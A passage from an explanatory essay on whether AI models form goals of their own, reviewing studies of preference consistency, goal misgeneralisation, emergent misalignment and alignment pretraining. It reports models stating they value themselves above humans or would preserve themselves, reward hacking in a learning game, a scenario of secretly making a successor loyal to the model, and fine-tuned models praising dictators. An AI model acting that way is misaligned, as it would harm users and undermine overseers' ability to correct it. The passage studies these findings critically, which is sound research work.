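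In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks on four later models. They compared three formats: one decision per round, all 25 decisions in a single prompt, and multiple choice.

| Model | Risk: separate rounds | Risk: single prompt | Risk: multiple choice | Sharing: separate rounds | Sharing: single prompt | Sharing: multiple choice |
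|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

In comparable experiments, people's average scores ranged from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for sharing. The two larger models scored above those ranges in every format, so the sensitivity that Chen and colleagues found was at least partly a weakness of earlier and smaller models. However, each of the separate rounds included the earlier dialogue, so a model could stay consistent by continuing the pattern in its previous answers, as the purchasing model does when its past orders fill the history.

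Wang and colleagues also assigned the models characters of different ages, education levels and occupations, which had no significant effect on consistency. In a separate set of games about sharing, cooperation and risk, however, the characters changed the models' decisions in 36% of comparisons. This is roughly what we would expect if a model's preferences depended on its assigned character but its consistency did not. However, Andrews reports that Wen (2025) found substantially lower consistency when prompts assigned expert roles such as "economist". Andrews recommends testing consistency within one role at a time, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

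Researchers don't seem to have repeated these budget tasks on the models of 2026, but they have run related tests. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose among assets described by expected return and standard deviation, answering with a single letter. Language models compute a score for each possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster prove that this is mathematically the same as adding a certain kind of random noise to each score and picking the highest total. A standard economic model describes a person's choice between, say, a bus and a car in the same way.

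The equivalence holds for any scores, so it isn't evidence that a model has preferences. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the scores behaved like utilities. The models ranked assets consistently and nearly always avoided assets that were worse in both respects. All twelve were risk-averse, to a degree that varied between developers. But moving an option within the list could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third asset could change how strongly a model favoured one of the other two.

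### Comparing 500 states of the world

Budget tasks cover a narrow range of choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have preferences about the world in general. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which one the model would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer.

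They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then fitted a utility model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A good fit means one set of numbers can account for choices across many pairs. The researchers checked the fit on comparisons they had held back from the fitting.

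A utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also chose more decisively, and their choices contained fewer cycles such as "x over y, y over z, z over x". Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the rate fell below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

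Mazeika and colleagues report some alarming preferences, including cases where models valued themselves above humans and cases where a model's preferences ran against the interests of specific individuals. They also found political biases, which they reduced by retraining a model on the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens. They conclude that value systems have "already emerged" in AI systems and do more than repeat biases from the training data.

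There is good evidence that models rank outcomes in an orderly way, but they could do so without having a value system. A program that always picked the outcome with the longer description would have no cycles, apart from ties. More realistically, a model might rank outcomes by how favourably people tend to write about them. Such a ranking would be consistent, would generalise to new pairs, and would probably improve with scale, since larger models know more about what people write.

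Mazeika and colleagues say that they rely mainly on stated preferences, meaning answers to questions about what the model would prefer. Choosing an outcome in these questions does not bring it about. When a model answers that it would rather preserve itself than help a person, it might be predicting what an AI character would say, and many stories contain AI characters who would say this. To find out whether the model acts on the same ranking, researchers would have to give it tasks in which its choices bring about the outcomes.

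### Wording, option order and forced choice

Much of the criticism of these tests concerns their format. Suppose a model scores option x 2 points higher than option y, and an option gains 0.5 points from being listed first. Under a logistic choice rule, the model chooses x 92% of the time when x comes first and 82% when it comes second, so it favours x in either order. If x leads by only 0.2, the figures are 67% and 43%, and the apparent preference reverses with the order. Buchanan and Foster describe a similar pattern in real models, in which the ranking stays fairly stable but its strength shifts, and the shift affects the choice only when two options are close.

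Mazeika and colleagues address the problem by averaging over both orders of the options. In the second case this gives 55%, a slight preference for x. A model that always answered "A" would score 50% for every pair, which is a sensible result for a model that ignores the content. But the average may not describe any answer the model would give in practice, since a deployed model sees the options in only one order.

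Forcing a choice can also produce a preference that an open question would not. In Wang and colleagues' games, replacing an open answer with a list of options significantly changed the models' decisions in 55% of comparisons. In these games, unlike in the budget tasks, the change affected all four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The change of format therefore affected the larger models' consistency scores less than it affected their preferences.

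*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found less consistent preferences than Mazeika and colleagues did. It tested five models on moral dilemmas at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. Only 8 of those fitted decisively, meaning that the model chose the higher-ranked principle at least nine times in ten. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking, 6 of them decisively.

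The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure consistency differently. In the moral test, every choice in a set had to fit the ranking, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report the share of triples that contain a cycle. Five hundred outcomes make about 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 1% would mean roughly 207,000 cycles. Moral dilemmas may also produce more near-ties than a comparison between a pet parrot and a war, and order and wording matter most when options are nearly tied.

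A more serious difficulty is that a model can choose consistently while ignoring the consequences of its choices. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu describe games in which GPT-4o could cooperate with another player or take advantage of them. Its aversion to ending up better off than the other player was 0.67 on their scale, compared with 0.24 for people. But its choices barely changed when the payoffs did, and they had little connection with what it predicted the other player would do. Similarly, if a buyer always paid for express delivery, regardless of the price or how many parts were in stock, we would suspect a habit more than a desire to have parts on time.

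Chen, Hansen and Lu argue that coherence isn't enough and that estimated preferences should also predict behaviour in situations that researchers did not use to estimate them. This requirement is close to Dennett's test and stricter than predicting choices on pairs held back from the same questionnaire.

### Choosing a goal when nobody sets one

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what the choices were about. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let the subjects choose their own goals. In each round of an alchemy game, the player picked one of six potions to brew, chose two or four ingredients in order, and learned whether the recipe was right. After 144 rounds, the players took a surprise test on all the potions. Nobody had offered to pay them for learning the recipes.

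The researchers compared 175 people with five models, running each model 50 times. Four were general-purpose models, and the fifth was Centaur, a language model further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recipes during free choice | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
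| Correct recipes in the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Rounds spent on an easier, two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Rounds repeating the previous potion | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Variety of potions chosen (entropy, maximum 1.79) | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

People tended to work through the potions, learn the recipes and then practise them in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen typically found one recipe and kept brewing it, which gave them excellent results until the test. Claude also stuck to one potion, which was the first on the list in every run, but usually never found the recipe. Gemini behaved most like people, but its runs didn't reproduce the variation between people.

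These differences were fairly robust. Telling models to act as the student participants did little to make them behave more like humans. The researchers also connected GPT-5.4 directly to the online game that people had played, and reached the same conclusions.

Before we treat these results as evidence about the models' preferences, we have to separate willingness to pursue a goal from ability to reach it, as Everitt and colleagues do. Suppose a purchasing agent must look up the stock, compare suppliers and submit an order, and succeeds at these steps 90%, 80% and 95% of the time when they are tested separately. If it used its abilities fully and errors were independent, it would complete about 68% of whole tasks. If it completes only 40%, it is probably not using its abilities fully, although combining the steps might also be harder than doing them one by one.

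When acrobatic moves replaced the potions in a version with the same structure and output format, Claude's success rate rose from 7% to 45%, and it searched through possible solutions far more systematically. So it was able to search, and the wording affected whether it did. GPT-5 may have scored low on the test because it couldn't learn six recipes, or because it kept choosing the same potion and so learned only one. When made to reason step by step, it brewed its chosen potion correctly 99% of the time but still repeated its previous choice in 98% of rounds. This suggests that it had spare ability that it didn't use to explore.

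### What this means for inherited goals

If models inherit goals from human data, we might expect them to choose goals as people do, so 50 runs of an ideal imitator should look like 50 different people. None of the five models passed this test. On a combined measure of behaviour, each model's runs were significantly further from the nearest person than people were from each other.

Centaur's failure is the most relevant because its developers trained it specifically to predict human choices, but there are reasons to interpret it cautiously. In the alchemy game, the history consisted of Centaur's own choices, and that history may have differed from its training data. Centaur's behaviour also depended heavily on how the software sampled its answers. It repeated the previous potion in 35% of rounds with the usual randomness and in 99% with the randomness turned off. An observer might therefore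 have described the same trained model as either restless or single-minded, depending on this setting.

The experiment also concerns an unusual goal. People often write about wanting money, safety or approval, but seldom about which puzzle they felt like trying next, so a model could inherit the common goals and still fail to reproduce human curiosity. The results are good evidence against assuming that a model will want whatever a typical person would want in its place, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a model can take on a demonstrator's goal when the context makes that goal clear.

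Later training could also have replaced inherited habits. Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5 and Qwen's behaviour as a sign of reward hacking, because the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback that nobody had asked them to collect. Reinforcement learning might well produce such a tendency, but the experiment included no base models for comparison.

### Consistency without a goal of one's own

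A model can also pass a consistency test because the people it imitates are consistent. Aguiar and Kashaev, for example, took Chronos-2, a model that only forecasts series of numbers, and trained it further on the purchases of 40,000 simulated consumers, all of which obeyed GARP. This lowered its errors in predicting real people's purchases by 17–18% over five or more choices and by 31% for the next choice alone. Aguiar and Kashaev argue that its forecasts inherit the general character of rational demand from the training data. If the model were set up to buy what it predicted, its purchases might look like a sensible customer's, but nothing in its training made the goods useful to it.

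A model that copies a mixed group of people can be inconsistent even if every person in the group is consistent. Suppose that a third of the people in the data rank three outcomes x, y, z, a third rank them y, z, x, and a third rank them z, x, y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. A faithful imitator that answered each question independently would give each majority answer two thirds of the time. Its answers to the three questions would form a cycle a third of the time, compared with a quarter of the time if it answered by coin toss.

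The low rate of preference cycles in Mazeika and colleagues' largest models therefore means either that people largely agree about most of the 500 outcomes, or that the models' answers reflect something more unified than a cross-section of the people in their data. Post-training could produce this unity by making the helpful assistant the default character. The coherence would then belong mainly to that character and would be weak evidence about the effects of imitation.

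The obvious way to check is to put the same questions to a base model and to the assistant built from it, but none of the experiments described here reports such a comparison. Most of the models tested had been through post-training, and the forecaster, which had only learned to predict, made no choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds a related gap, in that nobody has applied GARP to models trained with certain newer post-training methods.

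The firm with the purchasing model could easily run this kind of comparison, since the model has had only imitation training. The firm could offer it many combinations of prices and budgets and count the cycles in its choices. It could then state the same delivery time in days and as a calendar date, list the suppliers in a different order, and change how much a late delivery would cost. If the model kept the same ranking after the first two changes and adjusted its purchases after the third, that would be better evidence of an objective than a perfect score on the original budgets.

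## Training experiments in which the intended goal is known

The firm's engineers control the training data, which researchers who test finished models usually cannot do. They can arrange the data so that several objectives fit it equally well, train a model on it, and then test the model in a situation where those objectives would lead to different actions. Because they know which objective they intended, they can tell when the model departs from it.

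### The warehouse test

Suppose the firm decides to close a warehouse in two weeks and scrap any parts left in it. In the purchasing log, which contains no closures, the buyers ordered 200 parts whenever stock fell below 100. This protected them from shortages and suited the firm, because large orders saved on delivery and the factory eventually used every part. A habit of ordering 200, the buyers' goal and the firm's goal therefore all predict the same orders in these cases.

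The model's input is now a screen showing the warehouse's closing date and a stock of 60 parts. Parts cost $10 each. Before that date, the factory will need 100 parts with probability 0.7, 120 with probability 0.2 and 140 with probability 0.1. If the parts run out, a courier can bring more for $25 each, and the buyer gets an angry call.

| What the model learned | Its order | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A copied habit | 200 | Stock is below 100 |
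| The buyers' goal of avoiding shortages | 80 | This covers even the highest possible need |
| The firm's goal of cheap, reliable supply | 40 | Another 20 parts would cost $200 and save only $150 on average in courier purchases |

An order for 80 would suggest that the imitation had worked and the model had acquired the buyers' goal, although the firm would have preferred 40. An order for 200 is harder to interpret, because the model may have copied a habit or may be pursuing a full shelf for its own sake. It may also be unable to use a closing date, since no closing date affected an order in the log. Further screens could help, such as one with a low stock count and a note that the count is wrong and the shelf is full. A model pursuing a full shelf would then order nothing, while one that had copied the habit would still order 200.

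### Braking when the brake light is on

The best-known early case from imitation learning is in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes two models that learn to drive by behaviour cloning. One model's input shows the road and the dashboard, and the other's is the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the human driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to follow a misleading cue, braking when the brake light on the dashboard is on.

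Training might not correct this, as a small calculation shows. Suppose 1,000 frames of video contain five separate stretches of braking, each 20 frames long, and the light is on whenever the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of each stretch and on the first frame after the stretch ends, which makes 10 errors in total, so the rule is right 99% of the time. But once the model drives the car, the light comes on only if the model has already braked. The light is off at the start, so a model that follows this rule never brakes.

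De Haan and colleagues trained imitators on simple control tasks and Atari games. In one version of each task, the imitator's input included the expert's previous action. Imitators in both versions predicted the expert's actions in unseen demonstrations with almost no error. But those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform the task as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better than the others but scored lower.

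De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. An imitator given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one without it, but averaged 6.5 collisions rather than 3.4.

A car that never brakes is relying on a cue that worked only while a human driver was producing it, so we wouldn't say it has acquired a different goal. To find out which cues matter, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could act with any chosen subset of its inputs hidden. They then either asked the expert what to do in situations where hiding different subsets led to different actions, or let the network act with different subsets hidden and compared the scores. The firm could hide last week's order from its purchasing model and see whether the model did better.

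*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the brake-light problem as having a hidden common cause, since a hazard on the road leads both to braking and to the light coming on. The self-delusions that Ortega and colleagues studied are similar, because there too the demonstrator acts on something the imitator cannot see. Asking people what they prefer may not avoid the problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which models learned a reward function from people's preferences between attempts. The models confused causes with correlated features even with many comparisons.

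### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

An agent can also keep its skills in a new situation and use them for something its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with reinforcement learning agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

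The agent might have learned to run right or to head for the wall at the end. To test which, the researchers built a wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and continued through it every time. But the agent's critic, a component that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. One training process had produced two different substitutes for the coin in the same system, so it isn't obvious that the agent had a single goal.

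*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes another case from reinforcement learning, although here the agent had learned to imitate. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, receiving a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and following the partner worked well. The researchers then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner skilfully and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe its own rewards. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

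Both groups found similar results in other games.

| Source | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Langosco and colleagues | Reward for reaching a yellow line | Choice between a yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Langosco and colleagues | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
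| Shah and colleagues | Short games in which monsters were nearly always present and shields gave protection | Long games in which the monsters were soon gone | Kept collecting shields when it could have collected apples for reward |

Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They define it as a model behaving in a way that fits some other goal in a new situation where it could achieve the intended one. The definition doesn't require the model to represent that other goal internally or want to pursue it. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as able to do a task if a little further training, or a suitable prompt, would get it to do the task well. The sphere agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down, and they treat this as a loss of ability. By this standard, an order for 200 parts before the warehouse closes would be goal misgeneralisation only if the purchasing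 model could quickly learn to take closing dates into account, and if its orders fitted some other goal, such as keeping the shelf full.

Langosco and colleagues give a more formal test, which compares two explanations of the path τ that a system takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R P(R) × P(τ | R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d P(d) × P(τ | d)

The first line averages over the reward functions R that the system might be pursuing, and the second averages over the fixed rules d that it might be following. A system counts as misgeneralising if it receives little reward and its path is more probable under the first line than under the second. MEG does not include this comparison with fixed rules.

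The researchers calculated both quantities in a small grid. The calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that a system was pursuing a goal when it went straight to the place where the goal used to be, and about 7% when it had memorised a route and got lost after starting elsewhere. But the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and it requires choosing which goals to consider and how likely each is beforehand.

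More varied training often prevented the failure. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. The maze agent, however, still headed for the corner after training with the cheese at various places in a small region around it. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), reports an agent that learned to go for the coin although the coin was always at the right in its original training. The agent kept learning in the new levels, where it received no information about reward.

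### A language model that asked an unnecessary question

In Shah and colleagues' paper, the example closest to pure imitation uses Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, and involves no reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher a prompt with ten example dialogues. In each, a computer asked the user for the value of every unknown in an expression such as x + y − 3, then evaluated the expression. All ten expressions had exactly two unknowns.

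Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it tended to ask a redundant question. Given 6 + 2 to evaluate, for instance, it asked "What's 6?", although the prompt had instructed it to give the answer once all the values were known. The ten examples were equally consistent with asking for every unknown value and with asking at least one question before answering, so only the instruction distinguished between the two.

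The mixture-of-goals account explains this simply. The computer asked at least one question in each of the ten dialogues, so Gopher could plausibly infer a character that always asks one. Shah and colleagues describe this as a misgeneralised goal, and it meets their definition. But a tendency to ask a question first is close to a habit, and the experiment did not test whether Gopher would find another way to get its question answered if it could not ask. The evidence for unintended goals is therefore stronger for reinforcement learning than for imitation.

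### Models that describe their own risky choices

In these experiments, researchers inferred what a system had learned by observing its behaviour, but they can also ask a language model what it has learned. In *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model, which means they trained it further on a small, specialised dataset. The examples followed a consistent pattern, such as preferring risky options, but never described it.

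A training example might offer a choice between $50 for certain and a 10% chance of $400. The gamble is worth only $40 on average, so someone who keeps choosing such gambles isn't simply trying to earn as much as possible. The model has to learn this preference for risk from the choices alone, since no example contains a statement such as "I like risk".

After training, the model could describe the pattern without any examples in its prompt, saying for example that it took risky options. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained this way answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about their predisposition in choosing between two lotteries. Betley and colleagues also trained models to follow different patterns for different simulated people, and the models reported the right pattern for each.

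Later studies extended the finding. In one, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness*, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using randomly generated weights for the options' attributes. A model might weigh price three times as heavily as speed, for example. The models could then report their weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a rank-1 adapter, a very small change to a model, was enough to produce this kind of self-description.

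"Emergent Introspective Awareness" argues that models need some privileged access to their own workings to answer such questions. Another interpretation is that the model is imitating a character. Fine-tuning on someone's choices is imitation training, and a risk-loving character would explain those choices well. A model that has learned to write as this character might also describe itself as the character would, just as it might adopt the character's views on insurance or mountaineering. It would then be predicting what the character would say, without inspecting its own workings.

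More recent evidence suggests that models' statements about themselves are usually not very informative about their behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how models behaved in nine tests and asked them to predict the results. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, which still leaves about 94% of the variation unexplained. The same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Other models' statements about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own did.

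The findings are compatible, because Betley and colleagues asked about a single strong pattern they had just trained into the model, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about many ordinary tendencies. But in practice we would want to ask a model about its goals when we don't already know what its training taught it, which is closer to what Blandfort and Pawar tested. They also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict some of it, but the training changed the behaviour they were predicting, and the improvement didn't transfer broadly to other behaviour.

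### When narrow training has broad effects

In a later study, published in *Nature* in 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions, and in 6% of answers to a broader set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not arise when the researchers trained the models on secure code, or on flawed code presented as educational.

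The mixture-of-goals account suggests a reason. Suppose a malicious programmer writes flawed code 90% of the time and an ordinary one 10% of the time. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds that the author is malicious by nine, so four examples multiply them by 6,561. A model that has learned to write as a malicious character might do so on other subjects too. If the user asks for flawed code to use in a security course, both programmers would write it, so the flawed code doesn't change the odds.

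Some evidence from inside models supports this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified an internal feature that, when strengthened, pushes a model towards misaligned answers. The feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the model's original training text.

Nadaf tested the explanation more directly in a 14-billion-parameter model. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The differences in the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) gave a set of directions that distinguished the two speakers, and these directions overlapped substantially across four unrelated topics. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model with the directions removed from its activations throughout. Misaligned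 answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. When Nadaf added the directions to the original model without fine-tuning it, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

These results come from one model. Removing the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data, so it may have learned too little for any broader effect to appear. Nadaf also did not reproduce the original contrast. Training on insecure code gave 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and training on the educational version gave 4.5–8.0%, but the educational version should give fewer if the explanation is correct.

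Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the fine-tuning data, and they reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a generally evil character. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they changed only the format, rewriting advice as code or code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%.

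When the researchers instructed the original models to act as an evil character, the average correlation with distance was only −0.08, which suggests that fine-tuning does something different from evoking such a character. But the correlation varied widely between models, from −0.66 to +0.69. The main correlations are also for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so single answers are probably harder to predict.

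Both explanations could be partly right. Fine-tuning might make a malicious character more likely, but mainly in contexts that resemble the fine-tuning data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for the broad effect is still contested. It adds that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers.

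Betley and colleagues' models praised dictators without being trained to, so the experiments show clearly that narrow imitation can have effects its designers did not intend. The experiments are weaker evidence that the models acquired a new goal, because the tests score answers to separate questions. Praising a dictator in an answer doesn't achieve any outcome, and a model could give many such answers without pursuing any outcome from one conversation to the next.

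### Changing what models read about AI

Changing the text that models imitate is one way to test LawZero's claim that they absorb objectives from it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied only the training text about AI systems. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the training text. One model's documents described AI systems that behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described systems that behaved well.

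The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model must design its own successor and can either build in the goals its developers specified or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the scenarios drawn from articles, but not like those in the scenarios drawn from textbooks.

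| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents had a large effect, which carried over to scenarios that none of the documents covered. The negative documents had a small effect, which did not carry over to those scenarios. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so rates of 45% and 51% do not by themselves show a strong tendency to misbehave. They may arise partly because the models had not clearly learned what an AI assistant would do. The drop from 45% to 31% in the filtered model is better evidence that ordinary discussion of AI affects a model's behaviour.

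Differences remained after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. With a prompt that asked the assistant to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on only ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on the positive documents. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the one trained on only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, a text can have opposite effects on a base model and on the finished assistant.

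The timing of the positive documents made little difference. When they appeared only in the last 1% of base-model training, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. But training on the positive documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

This is the most direct evidence here that the content of imitated text affects the objectives a model appears to have. The models learned from descriptions of AI characters, though, and a character's goals can differ completely from its author's. A novelist who invents a power-hungry computer, for example, probably doesn't want power. On the mixture-of-goals account, the documents changed the probabilities the model assigned to different kinds of AI assistant before it was given the scenario.

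To test whether a model inherits its demonstrators' own goals, researchers would have to vary those goals. The firm could train one purchasing model on buyers who lose any money left in their budgets and another on buyers who keep it, then show both models the same screens with a new budget rule. Tice and colleagues' tests also consisted of single choices between two written options, so, as in Mazeika and colleagues' comparisons, the models never had to act on their answers.

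### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Standard Intelligence expects its imitators to become better at computer tasks than the people in their recordings. A chess experiment shows that if a model outperformed everyone it had copied, it would not follow that the model had formed a goal of its own and was pursuing it more effectively than people do.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in human games from an online chess site. The training data for each model included only games by players up to a certain rating, and omitted the ratings themselves. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 when the software nearly always chose the move the model predicted as most likely. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

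Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement by averaging. If each of k players is equally likely to have made any given move in the data, the ideal imitator's prediction is the average of their probabilities:

P_model(move | position) = (1/k) × Σ_i P_i(move | position)

Suppose that every player finds the best move 60% of the time and that their mistakes differ, so the model gives no single bad move a probability above 10%. If the software draws moves at random from the model's probabilities, it also finds the best move 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an imitator used this way can never do better than the best player it copied, because its expected score is the average of the players' scores. But if the software always chooses the most likely move, it finds the best move every time, because the players choose that move more often than any single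 mistake.

The results fit this explanation. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 chose the move a strong chess engine ranked best about 30% of the time at the lowest randomness setting, and 23% at the normal setting. Most of the benefit came from a few positions in which the players' blunders differed. The moves of players rated up to 1500 were less varied, so voting could remove fewer mistakes, which may explain why the third model did not improve on those players.

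The model looked more like an agent that wants to win when it played better. Its MEG score with respect to winning would probably rise too, though only the way the software picked moves had changed. Zhang and colleagues stress that their experiment shows errors being removed and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

Voting can't remove a mistake that most demonstrators share. If one buyer mistypes a quantity and another misreads a delivery date, the purchasing model will filter out both errors by always choosing the most likely order. But if nearly all the buyers spend their leftover budget in December, the most likely order in December is a large one. The model could become more accurate than any individual buyer and still keep a goal the buyers shared.

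### How often training produces an unintended goal

The reinforcement learning cases show that training can give a system an unintended objective even when the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for this. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, and some other goal must coincide with the intended one in training but diverge from it later. Most practical tasks probably meet both conditions. But an agent trained under them might still learn the intended goal, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which goal a training process will produce.

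The published cases are also a poor guide to frequency because researchers built many of them to go wrong, as Shah and colleagues say of their own examples. They suggest taking features that stayed fixed throughout training, changing them in tests, and estimating what fraction of the changes lead to goal misgeneralisation. For the purchasing model, the fixed features might include the number of warehouses, the currency and the absence of contracts longer than four weeks (the gap that would allow Krueger's planner without a time limit). If the firm tested 50 such features and changing 5 of them led the model to pursue an unintended goal, the rate would be 10% for that model and that list.

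Drawing up a similar list for a large language model would require knowing what stayed constant across an enormous collection of text. That text is far more varied than the levels of CoinRun, where changing 2% of the levels made a large difference, so it may rule out many simple misunderstandings of this kind. But it can't contain examples of conditions that don't yet exist, such as a world in which AI systems place most of the orders.

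## Looking inside models for goals and plans

The training experiments depended on finding a situation in which two candidate objectives lead to different actions. The firm may never think of such a situation for its purchasing model, and a made-up test screen may differ from a real one in ways that affect the model's orders. The firm could also compare the candidates by studying how the model computes its orders.

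### How a probe works

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each with its own activations. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a given piece of information from them. Suppose the firm wants to know whether its model distinguishes budget spenders from cost-cutters. Engineers interview some buyers about their aims, run the model on those buyers' screens and record the activations x at one layer. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that the formula

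P(budget spender | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

gives high probabilities for the spenders and low ones for everyone else. If a layer had only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1 and b = 0, then w·x would be 2.5 and the probe would give a probability of 0.92. The engineers test the finished probe on screens they did not use to fit it.

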